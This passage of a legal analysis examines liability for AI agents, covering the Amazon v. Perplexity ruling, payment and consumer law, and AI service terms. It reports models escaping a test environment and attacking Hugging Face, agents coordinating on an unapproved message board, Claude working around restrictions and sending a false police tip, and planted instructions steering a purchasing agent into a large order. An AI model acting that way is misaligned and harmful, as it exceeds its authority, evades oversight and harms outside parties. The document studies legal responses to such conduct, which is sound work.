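The court's ruling covers access under the two anti-hacking statutes, based on the evidence at an early stage of the case. The court wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It did not consider the other parts of a CFAA claim, such as whether the access was authorised, or decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

They also accepted that a company might count as having accessed a website if it had more control over its AI agent, or if its servers communicated with the website directly. Many AI agents already work that way. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which does its tasks on its own virtual computer. If a shopper asked Comet and a cloud-based agent to buy the same kettle from the same shop, only the company behind the cloud-based agent might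 face a claim for hacking.

If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon may have a complaint against the customer. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users. *Van Buren* makes such a claim difficult, because the customer has a valid account and has only used it in a way Amazon dislikes. A person would have a much weaker defence if Amazon had closed their account and they sent an AI agent back in through another one.

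Breach of contract is the more realistic risk for users. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. According to Wu, those terms let Amazon close the account of a customer who uses an AI agent in breach of them, though there is no evidence in the court record that it has done this to anyone for using the Assistant.

A website owner may still prefer to sue the AI company, which has more money than a shopper and can change how the software behaves. But the AI company may never have agreed to the website's terms. Wilson Sonsini mentions two torts that the ruling leaves available, interference with the website's contracts with its customers and trespass to chattels, which covers interference with movable property, including computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that unwanted messages were not a trespass unless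 they damaged a computer or impaired how it worked. Amazon would find trespass hard to prove in California, because a shopping agent that loads pages at roughly human speed does neither.

Contract claims can succeed after a hacking claim has failed, at least against a company that accepted the terms. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, which copied public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying public data was not access without authorisation. A lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

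### Arguments about the ruling

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, had argued in the case that it was Comet's users who accessed Amazon. It welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct, and reports that the court praised EFF's brief as the clearest explanation of the system. McCarthy also thinks the court replaced a bad precedent with a better one, but notes that it left *Power Ventures* in force.

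Goldman is more doubtful. He expects inconsistent results and high legal costs if courts have to examine how much an AI company does for its users, because nobody knows how much involvement makes a company responsible. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, and RMG relayed their requests to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. It is difficult to see why RMG was responsible for its customers' actions and Perplexity is not, unless the two cases rest on different legal theories.

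He also sees Amazon's side. The company had made it clear that it did not want AI agents in its store, and server owners need a right to refuse visitors to fend off attacks. But owners will claim this right more often than they should. If every website could turn its preferences into legal barriers, ordinary people would have to check whether they were allowed to visit.

Wu agrees with the result but disagrees with a test that depends on where the software runs. Wu would instead ask whose task the AI agent was carrying out. An agent carrying out a user's task would be presumed to share that user's permission. The website could rebut this presumption by showing that the AI company had used the visit for its own ends, for instance by copying prices for its own business while buying a kettle for the user. Under this test, Comet's failure to identify itself would not matter, because that failure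 only helped the Assistant finish what customers had asked for.

One objection is that the website's operator never sees the user's instruction and so cannot tell whose task the agent was carrying out. Wu answers that the operator can examine the requests reaching its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence in a lawsuit. The test would also not excuse an AI agent merely for trying to help. Alice's assistant was carrying out a task for her when it hacked Z, but she had no right to break into Z's servers, so the assistant could not rely on any right of hers.

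### The case since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (FindLaw, 2026). Amazon called Perplexity's software "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, and the case returned to the district court.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of having misled the Ninth Circuit, saying that evidence from servers contradicts what the judges heard (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). This is only an allegation, but the August ruling depended on how Comet communicates with Amazon. If Perplexity's servers turned out to contact Amazon's directly, Amazon could bring its hacking claim again on the point the judges left open.

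Amazon is also relying more on contract. The evening before it filed the complaint, it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Shoppers who used Muse saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" breached the conditions they had accepted as customers. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps them in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

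### AI agents that nobody sent

Everyone in the Amazon case agreed that a customer had sent the Assistant to Amazon's website, but no person had asked for the intrusion that OpenAI had to explain in July 2026.

The company had been testing its models' hacking skills internally, with some of the usual restrictions reduced. The models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol, an advanced model. According to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), Hugging Face said the models had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets.

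METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that more than 1,200 AI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). About 700 of them carried out the attack together.

Around the end of July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). In October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes further incidents on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these incidents, its model Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

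Some of these actions would not count as hacking even if a person had done them deliberately. In one incident, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. Anyone can send a tip through such a site, so the model did not need to get past any barrier. The case for calling an action hacking is much stronger when a model gets round a login or breaks out of one system to reach another.

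### Why there may be no offender

The attack on Hugging Face looks like the conduct the CFAA was written to punish. The models entered without permission and obtained information, and the cost of investigating probably passed $5,000. No customer came between OpenAI and its models, so if any person or company accessed Hugging Face, it was OpenAI.

The difficulty is intent, because a company's intentions normally come from the people who work for it, and apparently nobody at OpenAI wanted the models to enter Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, notes that liability would be clear if a person had done the same thing. The case is a good example of what law professor Gabriel Weil warned about, that AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable.

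A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI did intend its models to hack and was only mistaken about the target. Criminal law sometimes carries an intention over from one victim to another, as when someone shoots at one person and hits a bystander. But OpenAI meant its models to attack systems it was entitled to test, which is lawful, so there was no guilty intention to carry over.

Courts also sometimes treat people as intending a result that they knew was practically certain. That would cover a company that released hacking agents onto the open internet and told them to find a way into something, but not one that believed, even carelessly, that its test environment was sealed. A company's position would change if its staff noticed an intrusion and let it continue, because from then on they would have chosen it.

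A hacking claim by Z fails for the same reason. Alice was asleep, and nobody at Company Y knew that Z's servers were involved. Whether the court treated Alice or Company Y as having accessed the servers, it would struggle to find that the access was intentional.

The law in the UK or Singapore would not help Z much either. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they intend to secure access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. Singapore's statute, which was modelled on the UK Act, also requires the person to act knowingly.

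The CFAA is hard to apply even to a person who plants instructions for other companies' AI agents. Someone who puts those instructions on a public page may never contact the companies' computers. If access means entering a system directly, as the Ninth Circuit held for Perplexity, the attacker could argue that the victim's own software did everything. A prosecutor would probably have a stronger case under the part of the Act on knowingly transmitting commands that intentionally cause damage, which does not require access, or under the law of fraud.

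### Recklessness and negligence instead

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that criminal law has a place. He warned, however, that the need to prove intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind, could limit its use. He looked instead to state tort law and to the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. He considered the common law flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, but also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

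A victim like Hugging Face could sue in negligence without proving intent. This weakens Weil's warning, except where a company took every reasonable precaution.

The negligence claim has to be brought under other law, because the CFAA expressly excludes negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware or software from the private claims it allows. Congress added that exclusion in 2001, when the obvious worry was that hacking victims would sue the makers of software with security holes. It now also protects the maker of an AI agent that hacks a system, at least from a claim under the Act that the agent was negligently designed.

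Recklessness lies between intent and negligence. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason, while a negligent person may never have noticed it. Recklessness suits incidents like the one at Hugging Face because a victim would only need to show that the company knew its agents might escape, not that it wanted them to. This standard also protects a company that honestly failed to foresee the danger.

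### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The day before the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired it, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill he put forward with Senator Chris Murphy. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Congress has not passed it.

The operator of an AI agent, whoever puts it to work, would be judged on how they used it. Switching off an agent's safeguards and leaving it unsupervised on the open internet might well be reckless. The developer would be judged on the product, particularly on whether it had put reasonable limits on its models' ability to hack. A test of reasonableness is closer to negligence than to recklessness. If the final text made a lack of reasonable limits enough for liability, a developer could be liable for a danger it had overlooked, whereas an operator could not.

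It makes sense to have separate legal tests for developers and operators because they control different things. Alice could hardly be called reckless, since she had told her assistant to ask before doing anything serious. Company Y's liability might depend on what its own testing had shown, and on whether a company that builds an assistant on another company's model counts as the developer. OpenAI was both developer and operator when its models attacked Hugging Face. The reduced restrictions would be evidence against it under both legal tests, but it could answer that it had relied on an environment it thought was isolated.

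Hawley also wants the bill to make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and users who deploy an AI agent to commit crimes. This would change little for deliberate hackers, because a person who tells an AI agent to break into a bank is already using the agent as a tool, which is how the Ninth Circuit described the Assistant.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act would instead give people a right to send AI agents to large online platforms, which would settle much of the argument between Amazon and Perplexity in the users' favour. Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported its models' part in the Hugging Face attack. He cited the attack as a reason for legislation. The bill has not become law.

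A bill summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes "trusted custodial agents" that could shop, book travel, manage money and use social media for their users. The bill would require platforms to give these agents open and secure access, which users would keep if they switched agents. In return, the agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, and the bill would restrict uses of their data beyond what the task strictly required.

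The duty of loyalty would fill a gap that the Ninth Circuit left. If the company behind a shopping agent steered customers towards sellers that paid it commission, the customers would have a clear complaint, whether or not the company had "accessed" the shop. This duty resembles Wu's test, under which an AI company can no longer rely on its user's permission once it starts acting in its own interest.

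The bill does not determine who bears the loss when an AI agent exceeds its authority. The duties it imposes protect the user, but an AI agent can be completely loyal to its user while harming somebody else, as Alice's assistant was when it hacked Z. This omission matters more than it does under present law, because a platform that has to admit AI agents can no longer protect itself by keeping them out.

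## Payments the account holder did not approve

The firm in the purchasing example can dispute the contract with the seller, and it can also ask its bank for the money back. Payment law often sets an exact sum and a deadline for such requests, and in many cases nobody has to prove carelessness. But its drafters were mostly thinking of stolen cards. Someone who hands her card to a person she trusts gets much less protection than someone whose card is stolen, and a user who connects an AI agent to her account looks more like the person who handed over her card.

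### American bank transfers and debit cards

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets out how much of an unauthorised transfer the consumer bears:

- at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card or login is lost or stolen
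- at most $500 if she tells it later than that
- an unlimited amount for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the problem, if an earlier report would have prevented them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gives an example in its *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. A consumer knows on Monday that a thief has her card but reports it only on Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. She is liable for $50 of the first sum and $450 of the second. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, does not raise these limits, and the bank cannot raise them by contract.

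The limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. If an AI agent's overspending qualified, they would be generous to the consumer. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that gives the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave the "access device" (a card, PIN or other means of making a transfer), until she tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies the exclusion to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave, and makes her "fully liable".

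A consumer cannot show that a transfer was unauthorised just because an AI agent is not a person. If the agent is her tool, she initiated the transfer herself, and if the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, she gave that company her card or login. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) also concludes that the law presumes the transfer authorised even if the agent went beyond what she intended. This presumption applies whether the agent buys the wrong thing or pays too much.

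The account holder has a better argument if a stranger planted the instruction that her AI agent followed, because a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device from her by fraud. That rule would probably cover a stranger who tricked the agent into revealing her card number and then used it. The rule fits less well if the planted text only led the agent to buy something, since the stranger never obtained the card.

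Telling the bank that the agent has lost its permission protects the account holder against the agent's later transfers. But if they use the same login, the bank may be unable to tell their payments apart, so the account holder may also need to change the login.

### Credit cards

A US credit card holder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised charges, and often for nothing if the charge was made online. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority places an internet order using only the details printed on the card.

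Use is unauthorised here if the person using the card lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. State law determines whether the person had authority, including apparent authority, which depends on the cardholder's conduct. As with debit cards, the official comments make a cardholder liable when someone she trusted with the card exceeds her instructions. She will therefore rarely have a claim if an AI agent overspends without outside interference.

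The comments help her more on fraud. They cover a person who stole the card or who "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". Someone who plants an instruction never holds the card but has arguably initiated the purchase by fraud. The card issuer would reply that the AI agent initiated it, using authority the cardholder had given. The wording allows either reading, and a cardholder tricked in this way has a stronger case than a debit card user would.

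Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some consumers to use this right just because they dislike what their agent chose. If the claim succeeds, the issuer credits the consumer and the merchant bears the loss in practice. A merchant with too many of these chargebacks may face penalties or lose its payment processor. A merchant that delivered what the agent ordered ought to win, but it still has to contest the claim.

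The $50 limit also protects businesses, because organisations count as cardholders under the rule. However, an issuer that supplies ten or more cards for a company's employees can agree different terms with the company.

### Business bank transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every American state has adopted, governs transfers between businesses. A payment order is authorised if the customer authorised it or is otherwise bound by it under agency law, but the bank often does not need to prove this.

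A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password combined with a code from a device. Under Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, an order that passes the procedure is effective "whether or not authorized" if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith. Whether a procedure is reasonable depends on factors such as the usual size and frequency of the customer's payments. An AI agent with a valid credential can pass the procedure while following a planted instruction, and the customer then bears the loss.

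A business can improve its position in two ways. It can instruct the bank in writing not to accept certain orders, such as any above $5,000. A bank that ignores such an instruction cannot rely on the security procedure. The business can also recover the money by proving that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who had got into its payment systems or obtained security information from a source it controlled. This second method is unlikely to succeed after a prompt injection, because the bank would argue that someone who can steer the business's purchasing agent has got into its payment systems, and the business would have to prove otherwise.

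### Consent in the UK and the EU

Ashurst explains that PSD2, the EU's 2015 payment services directive, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 use the same test. If the payer did not consent, the bank must normally refund the whole payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK if someone misused a lost or stolen card or login. She may have to bear the full loss if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

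Neither law has a rule like the American one on trusted people who exceed their authority, and the difference can matter even for a small overspend. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes a consumer who sets a maximum of £200 and an AI agent that finds the product for £202. If she consented only to payments of up to £200, the whole £202 is unauthorised and she can ask for all of it back, whereas under Regulation E she would bear the full amount.

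The bank would answer that a payer consents in whatever form she and the bank have agreed, which may just be the use of a login or token. If the £200 limit existed only in the AI agent's settings, the bank never agreed to it and could not check it. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, amount and timing, and on the evidence for each.

Even an authorised payment can sometimes be recovered. A payer has eight weeks to claim a refund of a payment initiated by or through the payee if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the sum was more than she could reasonably have expected. This right seems to suit someone who told her AI agent to "buy the packaging", although the bank could point out that the agent's order specified an exact amount. In *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence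 payment*, Grabowski and Costea (2026) also distinguish payments by AI agents from those that a merchant initiates, such as a subscription charge, and conclude that existing EU law only partly addresses the risks.

A consent test is also hard to apply when planted text deceives an AI agent. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a customer's instruction to her bank was valid even though a fraudster had deceived her into sending her savings abroad. If an AI agent is only its user's tool, deceiving the agent may make no more difference than deceiving the user. The court did think a bank should hold back a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a customer's legal agent is defrauding the customer, but that exception is of little use here because the AI agent is not itself dishonest.

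A separate UK scheme reimburses people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The bank that sent the money must reimburse the consumer in most cases, up to £85,000, and then shares the cost equally with the bank that received it. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might copy the scheme for AI agents. That would protect consumers from planted instructions, but it would not cover the £202 purchase unless someone had committed fraud.

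### What regulators have done so far

British regulators have not yet settled any of this. In July 2026 the Treasury asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability should change for payments by AI agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026) notes that the consultation closed on 6 October. Clifford Chance reports that the industry also expects guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator.

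The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a directly applicable regulation. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, and Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved it on 5 May 2026. According to PwC Legal, the new rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so PSD2 still governs payments made in December 2026.

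Goodwin finds that current US rules do not specifically address payments by AI agents, but that they divide the risk between customers and banks clearly enough. It sees more uncertainty in disputes between users and agent providers. The proposed AI AGENT Act would also not settle who bears the loss from a mistaken payment.

### How signed mandates work

Engineers have tried to show sellers and payment companies the limits of an AI agent's authority. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

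The shopping agent drafts both mandates from the user's request. A separate screen, which must run on ordinary code, not an AI model, then shows the user the terms and collects her signature. If she is present at purchase, she approves the final basket. If she will be away, she signs "open" mandates containing constraints, such as a maximum price. The agent holds a cryptographic key tied to these mandates and later uses it to sign a "closed" mandate for a particular basket.

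Before completing the sale, the merchant must check that the basket matches the one it offered and satisfies every constraint in the checkout mandate. The company that supplies the payment credential similarly checks the payment mandate, as does the card network if one is involved. They must all use ordinary code, so planted text cannot override these checks. In the purchasing example, a $5,000 limit in the mandates would have stopped the $48,000 order.

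AP2 also has a rule meant to stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. The agent must not present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. However, the specification makes the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, and that agent is the part of the system most exposed to planted instructions.

Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies that offer payments by AI agents to register with it, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated and keep records of each transaction. Following these rules probably protects a company from Visa's fines, but customers can still sue it for exceeding the authority they gave it. Merchants remain exposed to chargebacks. Large merchants may be able to pass that risk to the agent's provider by contract, but smaller ones usually lack the bargaining power. PayPal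 has described how it could pass mandate data to card issuers, which would give merchants better evidence in a dispute.

### What a mandate can prove

A complete set of mandates and receipts is good evidence of which terms the user approved, what the merchant offered and what the agent bought, but it does not show why the agent chose that purchase. If planted text leads an agent to buy $4,900 of useless stock from an approved seller, every signature is still valid and the purchase meets every constraint, so the mandate helps the seller and the bank more than the user.

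A list of constraints also cannot include everything a sensible person would assume. Goodwin gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight meeting all the user's criteria but leaves only an hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags in again. Ashfords describes an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. Some participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable thought a well-drafted mandate would settle many questions about liability, but they worried that users would not understand what they were signing, particularly if they gave instructions in open-ended conversation.

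The value of proof that the agent exceeded its mandate depends on the country. In the UK or the EU, it supports the user's argument that she never consented to the payment. Under US consumer rules, it may only show that someone she trusted exceeded their authority, which leaves her liable to the bank. She would do better to claim against a company that should have checked the mandate and did not.

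The current version of AP2 does not specify how companies should resolve disputes or how long they must keep the evidence. It also does not cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. These omissions are important for longer chains.

### The $48,000 order on a card and by bank transfer

Suppose the buyer in the purchasing example is a consumer renovating her house, and her AI agent puts the $48,000 order on her credit card after reading the planted instruction. The other figures are unchanged, and the seller did not know about her $5,000 limit. The table compares her position under American law with that of a firm paying by bank transfer.

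| Payment and outcome | Buyer bears | Bank or card issuer bears | Seller bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer's card, and the agent counts as having authority | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Consumer's card, and the fraud makes the payment unauthorised | $0 to $50 | $0 | $29,950 to $30,000 |
| Firm's transfer, and the bank followed the security procedure | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Firm's transfer, and the bank ignored a written $5,000 limit | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |

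The second row applies to the consumer only if a court accepts that whoever planted the text initiated the payment by fraud. She should also return the goods instead of reselling them, because a payment she benefits from is not unauthorised. The result in that row depends on the issuer recovering the money from the seller through a chargeback, as issuers usually can for fraudulent online orders, and on the seller taking back the goods. If the seller had used an extra authentication step that shifts the risk under the network's rules, the issuer would bear the loss instead.

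In the fourth row, the bank refunds $48,000 and the firm hands over the $18,000 from the resale. The firm would have trouble getting this result if it had given its $5,000 limit only to the purchasing agent, because the bank would not have known about the limit.

A contract dispute between the buyer and seller can still change these sums. If the order binds the consumer, the seller can sue her for the price even after a chargeback. If the order does not bind the firm, the firm may recover its loss from the seller, although its bank owes it nothing.

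## Disclaimers, liability caps and indemnities

A buyer whose bank refuses a refund may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the AI agent. The buyer's contract with the supplier, which the supplier wrote, will usually determine how much the buyer can claim. Standard terms for AI services typically include a cap on damages and a disclaimer, which excludes promises the law would otherwise imply, such as that a product is fit for its purpose. Many also include an indemnity, under which one party must cover the other's loss if an outsider sues.

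### What users accept responsibility for

OpenAI and Anthropic both make users responsible for what their AI agents do. Under the section "Dots and Agentic Features" in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, version of 13 November), the user decides what "access, authority, and instructions" an agent gets and is responsible for what it does on the user's behalf. The user must also supervise the agent as closely as the task requires, which includes setting limits and reviewing its actions. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the user has to take the error up with the bank or payment provider, which in the United States can often refuse a refund.

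Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, use "Actions" to mean things the service does on a user's behalf, based on the user's inputs. The user is responsible for all Actions and accepts that they may not "operate as you intended".

Under this wording, a user could argue that an AI agent that did what she had forbidden was not acting on her behalf, or that an agent following planted text was acting on a stranger's input. Courts generally read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. Anthropic could answer that users expressly accept unintended results, so "Actions" must include them.

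OpenAI also warns that it has not developed or verified third-party apps and that users connect them at their own risk. The companies that build the apps accept separate terms, OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (17 December 2025). A user who loses money through an app may therefore need to read the app maker's terms as well.

Business terms deal with AI agents less directly. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". But OpenAI also promises that the service will broadly match its documentation, which could help a customer if a documented approval step failed. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no separate clause on agents' actions. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, and must decide whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them.

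### Caps and indemnities in current terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, apply to individuals outside Europe. The table compares them with Anthropic's consumer terms and both companies' business terms.

| Terms | Cap on the supplier's liability | Outsiders' claims that the supplier covers | Outsiders' claims that the customer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | None | None, unless the customer is a business |
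| Anthropic, individuals | $100 or 6 months' fees, whichever is greater | None | Claims arising from use of the service, including an agent's actions |
| OpenAI, businesses | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Claims over intellectual property | Claims over the customer's content, its applications or its breaches of the agreement |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | Claims over intellectual property | Claims over the customer's data or its breaches of the usage rules |

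All four sets of terms also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude direct losses too, so the cap matters only if that exclusion fails. The caps for businesses don't apply to indemnities, so an indemnity can cost either side more than a year's fees. OpenAI has replaced its May 2025 agreement, but according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the twelve-month cap and the indemnity for intellectual property.

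Neither company promises to cover a business customer if an AI agent deletes someone's files or breaks into a server. Customers promise the company much broader cover, particularly at OpenAI, where they must cover claims related to any application they build with its service. If Company Y had built its assistant on an OpenAI model, and the cloud provider Z had sued OpenAI over the hack, OpenAI could have asked Y to pay. If Y's terms had copied Anthropic's consumer indemnity, Y could then have tried to recover the money from Alice.

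Customers have even less protection when they use preview or beta versions. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less, and provide no indemnity. OpenAI's business agreement excludes all liability for beta services. Companies often release new agent features as previews, before anyone knows much about how they will behave.

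Other developers' terms are similar. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people checked each service's terms against 59 questions and settled their differences with a third reader. All six services disclaimed warranties, and none promised accuracy or clearly described what the service would do. The researchers object that users take responsibility for the output of a model they can neither inspect nor control. That objection is stronger for AI agents, because a user can ignore a bad answer but may be unable to reverse a payment an agent has made.

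### How far the terms bind a customer

American courts generally enforce these terms between businesses. A consumer can argue that a term is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. In California, whose law governs both companies' business terms for American customers, a court considers whether the contract was made through pressure or surprise and whether the term itself is harsh. A strong case on one point can make up for a weaker case on the other. A $100 cap is easy to defend for a free chatbot that answers questions, but much harder for an AI agent that the supplier has encouraged people to trust with a credit card.

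California law also prevents a company from excluding liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a company cannot cap the damages it owes for wilful injury either. This will rarely help the user of an AI agent, because normally nobody at the supplier intends the harm.

Another American rule, from the law on sales of goods, covers remedies that "fail of their essential purpose". If a contract entitles a buyer only to repairs and the seller cannot repair the product, the buyer regains the ordinary remedies. The rule fits poorly with a simple cap on damages, which involves no promise to fix anything, and courts may not treat an online service as goods. Both companies' business terms also state that their liability limits still apply if a remedy fails in this way.

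English law gives judges more control over contracts between businesses. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions in its standard terms must be reasonable. Judges consider each side's bargaining power and, when the term is a cap, whether the company could have insured against the loss. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of local taxpayers, which led the council to set its tax too low and lose about £1.3 million. The contract capped damages at £100,000, but the supplier had £50 million of insurance, and the courts held the cap unreasonable.

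However, a British business may be unable to use that Act against a model developer. OpenAI's terms apply Californian law to business use, and Anthropic's apply Irish law to British business customers. The 1977 Act generally does not cover a contract governed by foreign law unless one side imposed that law mainly to avoid the Act. The business would have a better chance against an English company that built the AI agent and sold it under English law.

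The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers in Britain stronger rights. An unfair term does not bind them, and a company that provides a service cannot exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill, or limit its liability for breaking that duty to less than the price paid.

Singapore has its own Unfair Contract Terms Act, based on the English one. It includes a rule, since removed from the English Act, that a consumer has to honour an indemnity only to the extent that it is reasonable. If Company Y tried to make Alice pay for the hack, she could point out that she had told the assistant to ask first and that Y had built the software that failed to do so.

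In the EU, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. Pandit and colleagues think the terms they studied may well fail this test, though this is their assessment, not a court ruling. A supplier also cannot use a contract to avoid its liability to an injured person under the new Product Liability Directive.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* show how much consumer law can change a contract. OpenAI promises consumers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK reasonable skill and care, sets no monetary cap on its liability and lets them sue in their local courts. People who use the same service for business lose most of these protections, because an addendum restores the cap and Californian law, and businesses must also indemnify OpenAI. European consumers are still responsible for what their AI agents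 do, since the service terms form part of the European contract. A court would have to decide whether that is fair when an agent has done something its user expressly forbade.

### What the terms do to outsiders

None of these limits reduces a claim by the people whose files leaked from Z, because those people never agreed to them. They can sue Company Y for their full loss if they can establish negligence or another ground. An indemnity only allows Y to claim the money from Alice after compensating the victims, and she may not have it, which would leave Y with the loss. Many American courts also will not read an indemnity to cover a company's own negligence unless the wording is clear.

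A contract can benefit outsiders even though it cannot take away their rights. England and Singapore have statutes that let a third party enforce a term meant to benefit it, and American law has a similar rule. AI companies use these rules to protect their business partners. OpenAI's terms name its suppliers as beneficiaries of its liability limits, and Anthropic's consumer terms do the same for its service providers. If Y's terms had a similar clause, the model's developer could hold Alice to the cap in her contract with Y, although she had never dealt with the developer. The identity theft victims could still sue the developer without any cap.

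### When a warning can help

A disclaimer may help a defendant against someone who has no contract with it. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's careless statement that a client was financially sound. The bank had given the statement "without responsibility", and the House of Lords held that the bank therefore owed no duty of care. A company whose AI agent answers questions from the public could try the same defence if its disclaimer was clear.

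English courts will not accept every notice of this kind, since the reasonableness test in the 1977 Act also covers notices outside contracts. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, knowing that the buyer would probably rely on the report. The House of Lords held that it was unreasonable for the surveyor to disclaim responsibility to the buyer.

In these cases, a notice protects the defendant by making it unreasonable for the claimant to rely on the defendant's statement. It is therefore no defence against Z or the identity theft victims, who did not rely on any such statement.

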